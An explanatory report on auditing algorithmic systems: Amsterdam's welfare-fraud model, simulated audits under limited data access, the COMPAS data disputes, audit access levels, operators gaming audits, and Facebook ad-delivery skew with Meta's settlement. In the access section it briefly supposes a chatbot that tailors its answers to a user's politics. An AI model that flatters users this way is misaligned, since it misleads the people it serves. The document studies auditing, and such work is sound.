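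These totals included confusion matrices for gender, nationality, parenthood and several age groups. They covered the training and test data, the trial on past applications and the live pilot, with versions of the model from before and after reweighting. The reporters could use them to confirm the first bias, see how the correction affected other groups and calculate fairness measures that the city had not chosen. They could also report on parents, a group the city's bias analysis had not examined.

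The arrangement required the reporters to trust the city, which could have supplied false figures. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched internal city reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

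The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing for this would have required splitting the totals into smaller groups.

### The dispute over the lesson

City officials regarded the project as a careful experiment. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to find out whether the system would work, not to make it work at all costs. The team had consulted the city's data protection officer, outside academics and Deloitte, compared the model with human decisions and published a description of it.

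The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, objected to the project itself. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in late 2021. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end, arguing that it infringed people's fundamental rights and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent. In response, the developers removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal.

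Evidence from outside Amsterdam suggests that officials should not rely on the wider public to represent benefit recipients' views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a slow welfare decision by a human and a faster one by AI with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were more reluctant to accept the AI. Other people overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The option of appealing to a human made little difference.

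The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the technology industry, objects more broadly to relying on audits. It argues that they treat bias as a fault to be fixed and distract from a question posed by the researchers Gansky and McDonald: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" It also warns that consulting affected people can be mistaken for democratic control. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients could influence the list of inputs but not whether the project went ahead, and elected city councillors learned of Smart Check only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

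Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "bias laundering" when an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, tests the system against that target and presents the result with the authority of an audit. They note that a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy. They argue that an audit should treat the delays, paperwork and appeals imposed on applicants as part of the system's performance.

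The pilot results ended Smart Check in 2023, when the model had screened no more than about 1,600 applications. The Participation Council's objections had not ended the project in 2022. Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. Without the tests, the city might have relied on the model's apparent accuracy and kept using it.

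Yet the earlier tests had helped the project continue. De Koning said the team could take the reweighted model to the next stage "because it was fair". If the pilot had also produced equal false positive shares and fewer investigations, the city would have had no statistical reason to stop, but the council's objection would have been just as strong. De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. No test of Smart Check could have answered that question, because it is about what the city should be looking for.

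Stopping the model did not remove bias from the process either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed its publication several times by June 2025, when the joint investigation appeared.

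## How limited data and access distort an audit

Amsterdam could not give reporters its welfare applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and sent back totals. Auditors often have to rely on totals like these or on incomplete individual records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits under such conditions to see when they lead to wrong conclusions. Group totals were surprisingly reliable, but individual records with missing or artificial data were often misleading.

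### The simulated audits

The researchers used two public datasets. One shows whether 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015 reoffended within three years. The other shows whether 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State between 2015 and 2018 had public health insurance. In each of 100 random splits, a simulated organisation trained a model on 70% of the records and left the other 30% for the auditor. The models predicted the outcomes moderately well, with AUCs of 0.73 for parole and 0.81 for insurance.

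The auditor's task was to measure the gap between two racial groups, with one of three levels of access:

- With group totals, the auditor receives a confusion matrix for each group and nothing about individuals. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights worked only from such totals in the Dutch childcare benefits case.
- With individual records and model outputs, the auditor can see each person's data and prediction, or run the model to get the predictions.
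- With individual records alone, the auditor knows the type of model and its settings but not its outputs. The auditor trains a copy on 70% of the records and tests it on the rest.

For parole, the gap was the difference between groups in how often the model predicted reoffending. For insurance, it was the average of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates. The researchers measured each gap on the complete audit data and calculated a 95% confidence interval. They then degraded the data and looked for three errors: finding a gap that did not exist, missing a real one, and misidentifying which group the model disadvantaged.

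The researchers also counted how many estimates fell inside the original interval. This test is stricter because an estimate outside the interval can still lead to the right conclusion. Both models had small racial gaps, so they created versions with large gaps by assigning 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

The table shows the share of estimates inside the original interval. In every row but the last, the auditor had individual records and model outputs.

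| What the auditor received | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the audit records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 3% of the audit records | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Records without the least important input | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Records without the six least important inputs | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| Records with 5% of key values missing for one group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
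| Synthetic records (from a generator called CTGAN) | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |
| Group totals with moderate random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Small samples and incomplete records

A small random sample is as likely to overstate a gap as to understate it. If the true gap is small, the error can reverse the conclusion. With a true gap of −0.07, where the minus sign means that the model disadvantages Black people, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 would have led an auditor to report a slight bias against white people.

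These shares are higher than the roughly 1% and 5% that random sampling alone would produce for a gap of this size in the parole data. The simulation also retrained the model for each split and resampled each audit file, which both add variation. An auditor testing one fixed model would probably see fewer reversals. When the gap was large, reversals were very unlikely at any of these sample sizes.

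Missing inputs distort an audit only if the auditor runs the model. If the operator calculates the predictions from complete records and then deletes some columns, the measured gap stays the same. But if the auditor submits incomplete records to the model, some predictions change. Estimates became unreliable when the parole data was missing five to seven of the least important inputs, or when the insurance data was missing two or three. Losing an important input could hide a large gap altogether, and an auditor without the full list of inputs would not know that anything was missing.

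The method used to create the large gaps probably exaggerates this effect. It assigned people to groups according to the model's own predictions, so anything that changes a prediction weakens the link between group and prediction. Real gaps may be less sensitive to such changes.

The effect was different when the researchers deleted values of the five most important inputs for only the disadvantaged group. The missing values created an apparent disparity when the model had treated the groups almost equally, and made a large disparity look slightly smaller. With just 1% of these values missing, an average of 72% of estimates fell inside the original interval if the auditor had the model's outputs, and 25% if the auditor had to copy the model.

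Auditing a copy of the model worked about as well as having the model's own outputs when the final test used the same number of records, but training the copy used up most of the data. For parole, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records than the original audit file contained to get 90% of estimates inside the interval. The simulation also assumed that the auditor knew the model's type and settings, which secretive operators may not disclose. La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit, had less information than the simulated auditor when it audited a family allowance fund's fraud model in 2023. It knew what the model was trained to optimise but had no labelled records, so it tested its copy on invented typical cases.

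*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a plain-language summary, argues that incomplete data usually lead auditors to underestimate disparities, so people should take a worrying finding seriously even if the data are imperfect. This advice is reasonable when inputs are missing, but it is less safe when one group has more missing values than another, because the simulations show that this imbalance can create a disparity where there was almost none.

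### Why noisy totals worked and synthetic records did not

Even totals can reveal information about individuals. Suppose an agency reports that its model flagged 40 people in a district, then reports 41 after one more person applies. Anyone who knows who that person is can tell that the model flagged them. Differential privacy guards against this by adding a calibrated amount of random noise to each published figure, which limits what anyone can infer about a single person.

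In the simulations, the operator added noise to every count in the confusion matrices. The average size of the noise was 1/ε, where ε is a privacy setting chosen by the operator. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. At ε = 0.5, each count was off by two people on average, and at ε = 0.05, by 20. The setting also limits what anyone can learn about a given person. At ε = 0.5, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

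Noise of two or three people hardly matters in a large group. If a model flags 2,100 of 3,000 people, that noise changes the 70% rate by about 0.1 percentage points. By comparison, an auditor with exact records for a random 250 of those people would have a margin of error of about 6 points. With the full audit files, all estimates from noisy totals fell inside the original interval at ε = 0.5, and between 63% and 99% did so at ε = 0.05.

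Zaccour and colleagues conclude that totals from more than 5,000 people are reliable at ε = 0.05, and that totals from 1,000 people need an ε of about 0.5. The second conclusion is too optimistic for small gaps. If exact records for 1,000 people point to the wrong group more than 10% of the time, totals from the same people can't be wrong less often after the operator adds noise.

Totals did well in this comparison because the operator counted everyone in the audit file, using all the inputs and the model's real predictions. Complete individual records would have been at least as accurate, but they reveal much more about each person, so organisations are more likely to shorten or alter them before sharing.

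An auditor with only totals can't find out why a gap exists. The groups are also fixed in advance, which is why the reporters in Amsterdam could not examine migrant women. Smaller groups make the noise larger relative to each count. Any flaw in the recorded outcomes, such as using cost as a measure of illness, also affects the totals. Zaccour and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish at least noisy totals and to give auditors deeper access.

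One compromise lets auditors run their own queries on the data without seeing individual records. Auditors of recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion did this with a remote tool that returned noisy totals. Such tools give auditors more freedom than a fixed table does, as long as the company cooperates and permits a wide enough range of queries.

Synthetic data seem to offer even more freedom. A program learns the statistical patterns in real records and generates records of made-up people with similar characteristics, so the auditor gets a full table of individuals without anyone's actual data. The consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit have both presented synthetic data as an audit tool.

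The simulations tested four synthetic data generators, and all four understated disparities. Data from PrivBayes suggested that the groups were treated equally, whether the true gap was small or large. Data from the other three showed only part of the gap. A generator can reproduce a population's average age, income and racial mix but lose the links between race and the other inputs, which group gaps depend on. Generators also tend to drop unusual records, which are more likely to belong to minorities. Zaccour and colleagues advise against using synthetic data to assess fairness at all.

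Operators can also apply differential privacy when they train a model, which protects the people in the training data but not those in the audit file. In parole models, this reduced accuracy from 67% to 62–64%. Auditors of these models needed larger samples and a complete set of inputs.

The simulated auditors had several advantages over real ones. They knew everyone's race, had correct outcomes for everyone and faced only one kind of data problem at a time. In an earlier investigation, Lighthouse Reports could compare only how often a model selected each group, because officials withheld the outcomes on privacy grounds.

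### How outsiders rebuilt the COMPAS data

The audit of COMPAS, a criminal risk score, shows how disputes arise when outsiders have to assemble the data themselves. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. To find out who had reoffended, they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from another county office and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found an error rate of 3.75%.

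Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a bigger mistake. ProPublica wanted to know who was arrested again within two years, but its criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it should have left out everyone scored after 1 April 2014. It left out only those who had not been arrested again. The other 998 stayed in the file of 7,214 people and raised the recorded reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

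The mistake affected some metrics much more than others:

| Metric | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Reoffending rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Positive predictive value, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
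| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The mistake affected only people who reoffended, so it did not change the false positive rates, which are calculated from people who did not reoffend. It barely changed the false negative rates, because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still held.

The mathematical conflict that Chouldechova described using the same flawed file also remains after the correction. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal across groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.8 times the rate for white defendants with the corrected figures, compared with 1.6 times with the uncorrected ones.

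Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, used ProPublica's file for its rebuttal and also missed the error. By the time Barenstein reported it in 2019, the file had become a standard test for fairness research. Others could find and correct the error because ProPublica had published its data, which the researchers who studied pymetrics were not allowed to do.

A second dispute concerned the formula behind the score. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after adjusting for age, sex, past crimes and later reoffending. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* criticised the company for comparing racial groups without such adjustments. But the adjustments only work if they reflect how COMPAS uses those facts, and ProPublica did not have the formula.

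Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS recidivism score in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Northpointe's documents described the score as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age had the same effect. In the Broward County data, the lowest scores at each age followed a curve instead of a straight line, so the documents appeared to be wrong or misleading. When they subtracted their estimate of the effect of age, they found that the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. They concluded that ProPublica's adjusted result was invalid because it assumed a straight-line relationship with age.

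That criticism is not quite accurate, because ProPublica's published analysis sorted defendants into three age bands. The bands are crude, since they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. The reconstruction was also incomplete, because the researchers had all four questionnaire items on criminal involvement but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They acknowledged that only the designers of COMPAS could check their conclusions.

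Outsiders did not agree on how many inputs the score had. Researchers described a model with 137. In January 2018 the company, by then trading as equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score used only six, and that most of the others measured defendants' needs. Rudin and colleagues still gave the number as 137 later that year. An auditor who doesn't know the inputs can't tell which ones are missing from a dataset.

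Zaccour and colleagues blame disputes like these largely on poor access. Access to the formula and all its inputs would have settled whether race affected scores after a proper adjustment for age, and official follow-up records might have prevented the matching errors. But the central dispute was whether to judge COMPAS by its false positive rates or its positive predictive values, and better access would not have resolved it because both sides could already calculate those measures.

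### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for an audit, while Cen and Alur call it the minimum. Both can be right, since a minimum may not be enough, but the two positions lead to different priorities.

Cen and Alur note that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and on chance. Auditors who see only the data or the design can therefore spot warning signs, but they cannot tell how the finished model behaves. Testing the model itself provides direct evidence of its behavior. It also lets auditors try situations that haven't happened yet and repeat the same test after the developer changes the model. The operator does not have to reveal how the model works for auditors to run these tests.

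Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test. A harmful output proves that a problem exists, but an auditor can miss the problem by trying the wrong inputs. Black-box tests also reveal little about why a system fails or appears safe. For example, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the model gave a safe answer on its own or a separate filter blocked a harmful one.

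Casper and colleagues give an example of what white-box access could add. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Black-box tests can only compare examples of its answers. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's internal signals distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they did not, that would be stronger evidence than similar answers that the model treats both groups alike. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading these signals are still imperfect.

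The table combines the two papers' accounts of what each kind of access can establish.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether some groups are scarce or the data contain harmful material | How the finished model behaves |
| Training method | What the developer set the model to optimise | How the finished model behaves |
| Black-box access | How the model responds to the inputs tested | Untested inputs, causes of failures and the developer's intentions |
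| White-box access | Which internal parts contribute to a result | The developer's reasons and how people use the output |
| Documents and staff | Why the developer made its choices and what internal tests found | Whether the running system matches the description |

Facebook's news feed shows why the training method can matter. Around 2017, one of its formulas gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify or abandon the weighting.

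The papers disagree partly because they focus on different systems. Cen and Alur's main example is New York's hiring law, which requires auditors to compare selection rates. For that task, they see no clear need for more than black-box access and a realistic set of applicants. Casper and colleagues draw many of their examples from large language models, which accept almost any text and can fail in unexpected ways. But even a narrow audit needs good data, as Goyal and colleagues found. An auditor with unlimited ability to run pymetrics' hiring models could still have missed the gaps in individual jobs if the test applicants did not resemble the real ones.

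Casper and colleagues also worry that black-box audits will set a precedent. As of early 2024, the publicly known external audits of the most advanced AI systems had relied on black-box access, and companies had lobbied to keep audits that way. A weak audit can give regulators and the public false confidence. Cen and Alur are more concerned that auditors have limited time and money, and that a test designed around one system's internals cannot become a common standard.

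### Who has to prove what

When evidence is limited, the result of an audit can depend on what the auditor assumes. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a statistical test of a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system complies, it passes unless the evidence shows otherwise, but under the opposite presumption the operator has to supply enough evidence to clear it.

Suppose the law allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points in selection rates, and an employer's software selects 60% of men and 50% of women. With records for 100 people of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 24 points. The auditor cannot tell from these records whether the gap is above or below 5 points, so the software passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes a violation. With records for 10,000 people of each sex, the interval is about 9 to 11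 points, and the software fails under either presumption.

If the auditor presumes compliance, an operator with something to hide benefits from supplying little data. New York's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify which presumption applies. They also let employers leave out some past data if they disclose that choice. Presuming noncompliance would encourage operators to share more data, but it would be harder on small employers, which may have fair software but too few applicants to prove it.

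### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets. Cen and Alur think the training method is probably the most valuable secret in a commercial system. Under California's privacy law, businesses do not have to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments. A leak could also make a model easier to misuse.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can analyse a model's internals through a remote connection while the model stays on the company's servers. In one version, auditors first practise on a mock model and mock data, then submit their tests to run on the real ones. Some results could still help someone reconstruct the model, so the researchers suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Auditors who need full access could work in a secure room at the company. That is expensive, but the International Atomic Energy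 Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites.

Legal duties can further reduce the risk that auditors will leak a company's secrets. Financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements, and US law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make auditors no more likely to leak secrets than the company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

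Rudin and colleagues question whether criminal justice needs secret models. Several studies, including some that used the Broward data, found that simple formulas based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as complex models. A judge could work out some of these formulas by hand. If simple formulas are as accurate, protecting trade secrets in this field has little public benefit, although the argument doesn't extend to systems that simple formulas cannot match.

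Privacy is a stronger objection, because the people in the records have not agreed to an audit. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for a purpose. Zaccour and colleagues point out that it also requires the data to be adequate for that purpose, so providing a file too damaged to support an audit does not comply either. Depending on the question, totals with noise added or access in a secure environment may protect people better than releasing a reduced file.

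The unusually deep access in Amsterdam and at pymetrics depended in both cases on the operator's consent. Technical safeguards make it easier for an operator to agree, but only a legal duty would give auditors access when an operator refuses.

### Operators that prepare for the audit

An operator that knows which cases an auditor will test can adjust the system to pass while treating everyone else as before. It could also select or alter the data it hands over. The simplest protection is for auditors to choose the test cases themselves, or get them from an independent source, and keep them secret.

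Research in 2025 and 2026 has looked for stronger protection against manipulated audits. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies auditors who already know something about the correct answers. For example, an auditor with independent records of who repaid their loans could check whether a lender's predictions are plausible as well as equal across groups. A lender that changed its predictions to look fair would then risk making obvious errors.

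It is difficult for an auditor to keep test cases secret when each one has to be sent to the operator. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which both sides know a long list of possible cases, but cryptography hides which ones the auditor checks. The operator can still adjust its outputs for the whole list, although changing more of them makes detection more likely. If the list does not represent the people the system usually scores, a good result may not apply to them.

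Operators can also improve a score without reducing the harm it is supposed to measure. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) simulates a platform that recommends harmful posts, each of which has two versions that are equally harmful but receive different audit scores. The platform can improve its result by showing more of the version that scores better. The proposed remedy is to group equivalent posts and give every post the worst score in its group. This prevents that tactic, but someone has to decide which posts are equivalent. The tests used only artificial data.

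An operator can also manipulate the system after the audit is over. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves that the room for doing so depends on how many cases the auditor left unchecked. It also finds that choosing cases to measure current fairness accurately leaves the auditor less able to prevent later changes. In the paper's experiments, the changes were much smaller than the theoretical worst case but followed the same pattern. Both this paper and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* suggest continued or repeated checks after the first audit, which would require auditors to keep their access while the system is in use.

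## Testing Facebook's advertising system from outside, and EU law on researcher access

An operator has less chance to prepare for an audit when the auditor looks like any other customer. Several research teams have studied Facebook's advertising system by buying ads and checking who saw them. They found that Facebook showed some job ads mostly to men and others mostly to women, even when the advertiser had asked to reach both. Under a settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, Meta, later built a system to reduce such differences in housing ads. In the European Union, researchers can now apply for data that advertisers don't see.

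### From paired applications to paired ads

The method grew out of experiments with job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. Social scientists have used such experiments for decades to measure discrimination in housing and employment, as *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) recounts. In ad tests, researchers reverse the design by sending different ads to one audience instead of different applicants to one employer.

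Buying ads is one of four common ways to study a platform without its help:

- **Scraping:** A program collects pages from the platform automatically. This can produce a lot of data, but only about what the platform displays.
- **Fake accounts:** Researchers create profiles that differ in one characteristic and compare what each one sees. In one such test, Datta and colleagues found that Google accounts marked as female saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs. They could not tell whether Google's algorithm or competition between advertisers was responsible. Most platforms also forbid fake accounts.
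- **Data from users:** Volunteers record what they see or hand over copies of their data. The experiences are real, but volunteers may differ from other users.
- **Paid test ads:** Researchers place ads and read the reports that the platform gives every advertiser. This costs money, and the researchers depend on what those reports include.

### Identical targeting, different audiences

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. Each time it has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

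total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click on a job ad, and Facebook predicts a 2% chance that Tom will click and a 1% chance that Maria will. If we ignore ad quality, the ad is worth 4 cents in Tom's auction and 2 cents in Maria's. If a rival ad is worth 3 cents in both, Tom sees the job ad and Maria doesn't. A small difference in predicted interest can therefore determine who sees an ad.

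In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested how this process affects who sees an ad. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. Within each experiment, they kept the target audience, budget and timing the same and changed only the ad, so any difference in who saw the ads had to come from how Facebook handled the ads' content.

The audience for a bodybuilding ad was more than 75% male, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was more than 90% female. The picture affected the audience most, while changing the headline or the text made little difference. When the researchers swapped the pictures halfway through a campaign, the audiences almost completely reversed within an hour.

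To test whether Facebook's ad delivery depended on users' responses or on the picture itself, the researchers made images 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the picture. Among all US users, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience about 58% male, compared with 44% for feminine ones, and the invisible versions reached similar audiences to the visible ones. Users could not have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically.

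The team then advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Among the housing ads, about 73% of the people who saw an ad for luxury rentals were Black, compared with 51% of those who saw an ad for cheap houses to buy.

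Budget also affected who saw an ad. When the researchers ran the same ad with daily limits from $1 to $50, the audience went from more than 55% male at the lowest budgets to less than 45% male at the highest. Other advertisers apparently pay more to reach women, so a low-budget campaign loses more of the auctions to show ads to women. An employer with little money could therefore end up excluding women without choosing to.

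### How the researchers inferred race

Facebook told advertisers the gender, age and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Ali and colleagues estimated race from location, using public voter records from North Carolina that include each voter's race. They uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, and Facebook matched the names to accounts. If 700 of 1,000 people who saw an ad were in the areas where the list contained only Black voters, the audience was about 70% Black. The researchers could not classify the roughly 10% of people reached who were outside all of these areas.

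Inferring race from location can mislead if people in different regions want different things. For the housing ads, the researchers addressed this by running each ad twice and swapping the races between regions the second time. They did not do this for the job ads, so some of the apparent racial skew in lumber or taxi jobs may reflect regional differences in the labour market. The gender figures do not have this problem, because Facebook reported gender directly.

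The lists contained equal numbers of Black and white voters, but an ad could still reach more of one group simply because that group had more Facebook accounts or spent more time online. In the housing test, even a neutral ad that linked to Google reached an audience that was roughly 70% Black. Ali and colleagues therefore counted only differences between ads that ran at the same time as evidence of skew.

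### Why click rates miss the harm

Advertisers usually judge a campaign by its cost per click and its click rate, the share of views that lead to a click. Suppose an employer pays for 2,000 views, and Facebook shows the ad to 1,800 men and 200 women. If 36 men and 4 women click, the click rate is 2% for both sexes. It would also be 2% for both if Facebook had shown the ad to 1,000 men and 1,000 women and 20 of each had clicked. The click rate describes only people who saw the ad, so advertisers can't tell from it that Facebook showed the ad to far fewer women than men.

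High interest among women doesn't guarantee that they will be shown an ad either. In an earlier experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker, ads promoting careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although the women who saw them were more likely than the men to click. When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures during their campaign, the audiences reversed but the click rates of men and women did not change significantly.

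An employer could see from Facebook's report that 90% of the people who saw an ad were men. But the report does not show how many men and women were online and eligible to see it, or who would have been shown a different ad. An employer with one vacancy has no second ad to compare it with. A woman who never saw the ad can't complain because she doesn't know about the vacancy.

### Separating skew from qualifications

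The 2019 results left Facebook with a possible defence. US law allows employers to prefer qualified people, and perhaps more men than women in the audience had the skills for lumber work. To control for this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications at employers whose workforces had different proportions of women. If the platform considered only qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same share of women.

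The researchers ran each pair of ads at the same time on Facebook and LinkedIn, with a budget of $50 per ad. They repeated each test on three audiences, each with roughly equal numbers of men and women, and used the same formula for statistical significance as the study of pymetrics' hiring software.

| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women | Tests with significant skew on Facebook | Tests with significant skew on LinkedIn |
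|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% women) | Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19%) | Netflix (35%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Car dealerships (18%) | Jewellery shops (62%) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Facebook's delivery of the ads reproduced the existing pattern. The Instacart ad reached a higher proportion of women than the Domino's ad, and the Netflix ad reached a higher proportion than the Nvidia ad. The ads in the table were set to find people likely to apply, so Facebook could have argued that it was only following the advertiser's instructions. To address this, the researchers repeated the Facebook tests with ads set to reach as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but at least two of three tests for each job still showed significant skew.

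The LinkedIn results are weaker evidence than the row of zeros suggests. LinkedIn did not report gender, so the researchers used an audience of male voters from some counties and female voters from others, and inferred gender from location. LinkedIn also hid the location when two or fewer people in a county saw an ad, which left 31–43% of views unclassified. In one test, women accounted for 232 of 426 classified views of the Instacart ad and 233 of 474 views of the Domino's ad, a difference of 5 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 12. LinkedIn's skew was probably smaller than Facebook's, but a moderate skew could have gone undetected. The single significant result could also be due to chance, since nine tests of a fair system would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time.

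### What test ads leave unknown

The paired jobs rule out qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in interest. Facebook may have learned from past behaviour that women click more often on grocery delivery jobs, or it may have associated a company's logo with women. Outsiders can't tell these causes apart because they can't see the training data or the predictions. The legal significance is also unsettled. Ali and colleagues deliberately used the word "skew" rather than "discrimination", and both papers leave open whether a US law that protects websites from liability for other people's content would shield the platform.

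The tests also do not measure what happened to the people Facebook did not show the ads to. A woman who never saw the Domino's ad might have ignored it if she had, might have found the job elsewhere, or might have missed the only vacancy that suited her. To measure the effect on applications and hiring, researchers would need to follow people after the auction, including those who did not see the ad.

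Groups that the platform doesn't report on are the hardest to study. Researchers could use voter records to compare Black and white people in one state, but the records had too few people of other races to include. Both studies treated gender as male or female because those were the categories in the records or reports. Using voter records would not work for studying disability or sexual orientation, which they don't list, or for studying race in countries that don't publish voters' race.

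Finally, researchers can measure only how Facebook delivers their own ads, so they cannot conclude that every ad for lumber work reaches mostly white men. More tests would help, but Imana and colleagues spent nearly $5,000 and several months on theirs.

### Audits that run through the platform

In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2022), the same three researchers proposed giving approved auditors limited access to the platform's relevance estimator, the model that predicts how interested a person will be in an ad or post. An auditor would choose the content and the people, and the platform would calculate the relevance scores. The auditor would get only summary results for each group, with enough random noise added to satisfy differential privacy.

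Such an audit would separate the effect of the platform's predictions from the effects of budgets, rival bids and who happened to be online. Tests that use paid ads mix these together. The audit would work for posts as well as ads, and the platform would not have to hand over its code or anyone's individual scores.

Because of the noise, an auditor needs data on more people to get an equally accurate result. For one measure of fairness, the researchers calculated that the auditor would typically need about four times as many people, and never more than 6.34 times as many. That is feasible for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but less so for an audit of a small minority.

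Unlike paid ads, a special interface would show the platform which requests came from auditors, so the platform could return scores from a different model. An auditor could partly check for this by also buying ordinary ads and comparing their audiences with the scores. A platform would also have little reason to build the interface unless a law required it.

### The settlement and Meta's correction

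The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system was to blame, and the study by Ali and colleagues appeared days later. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued, alleging that Meta's algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected attributes to choose who saw housing ads. The two sides had already agreed on a settlement, which a court approved six days after the lawsuit. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* It also stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing ads and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

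The system compares the audience an ad has reached so far with the audience that could have seen it. For each group it calculates two shares. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all ads that Meta showed to the target audience in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

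If women have an eligible ratio of 55% but account for 70% of an ad's views, the variance is ½ × (15 + 15), or 15 percentage points. The system would then lower the ad's bids in some auctions and raise them in others to bring women's share of views closer to 55%. Users report their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The part of the system that adjusts the bids does not receive individual users' gender or estimated race.

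Under the settlement, the variance must be 10 points or less by gender for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and by race for 81% of them. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta paid and the Justice Department approved, checked the figures every four months. In a December 2023 update to Austin's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta announced that the second of these reviews had confirmed its compliance.

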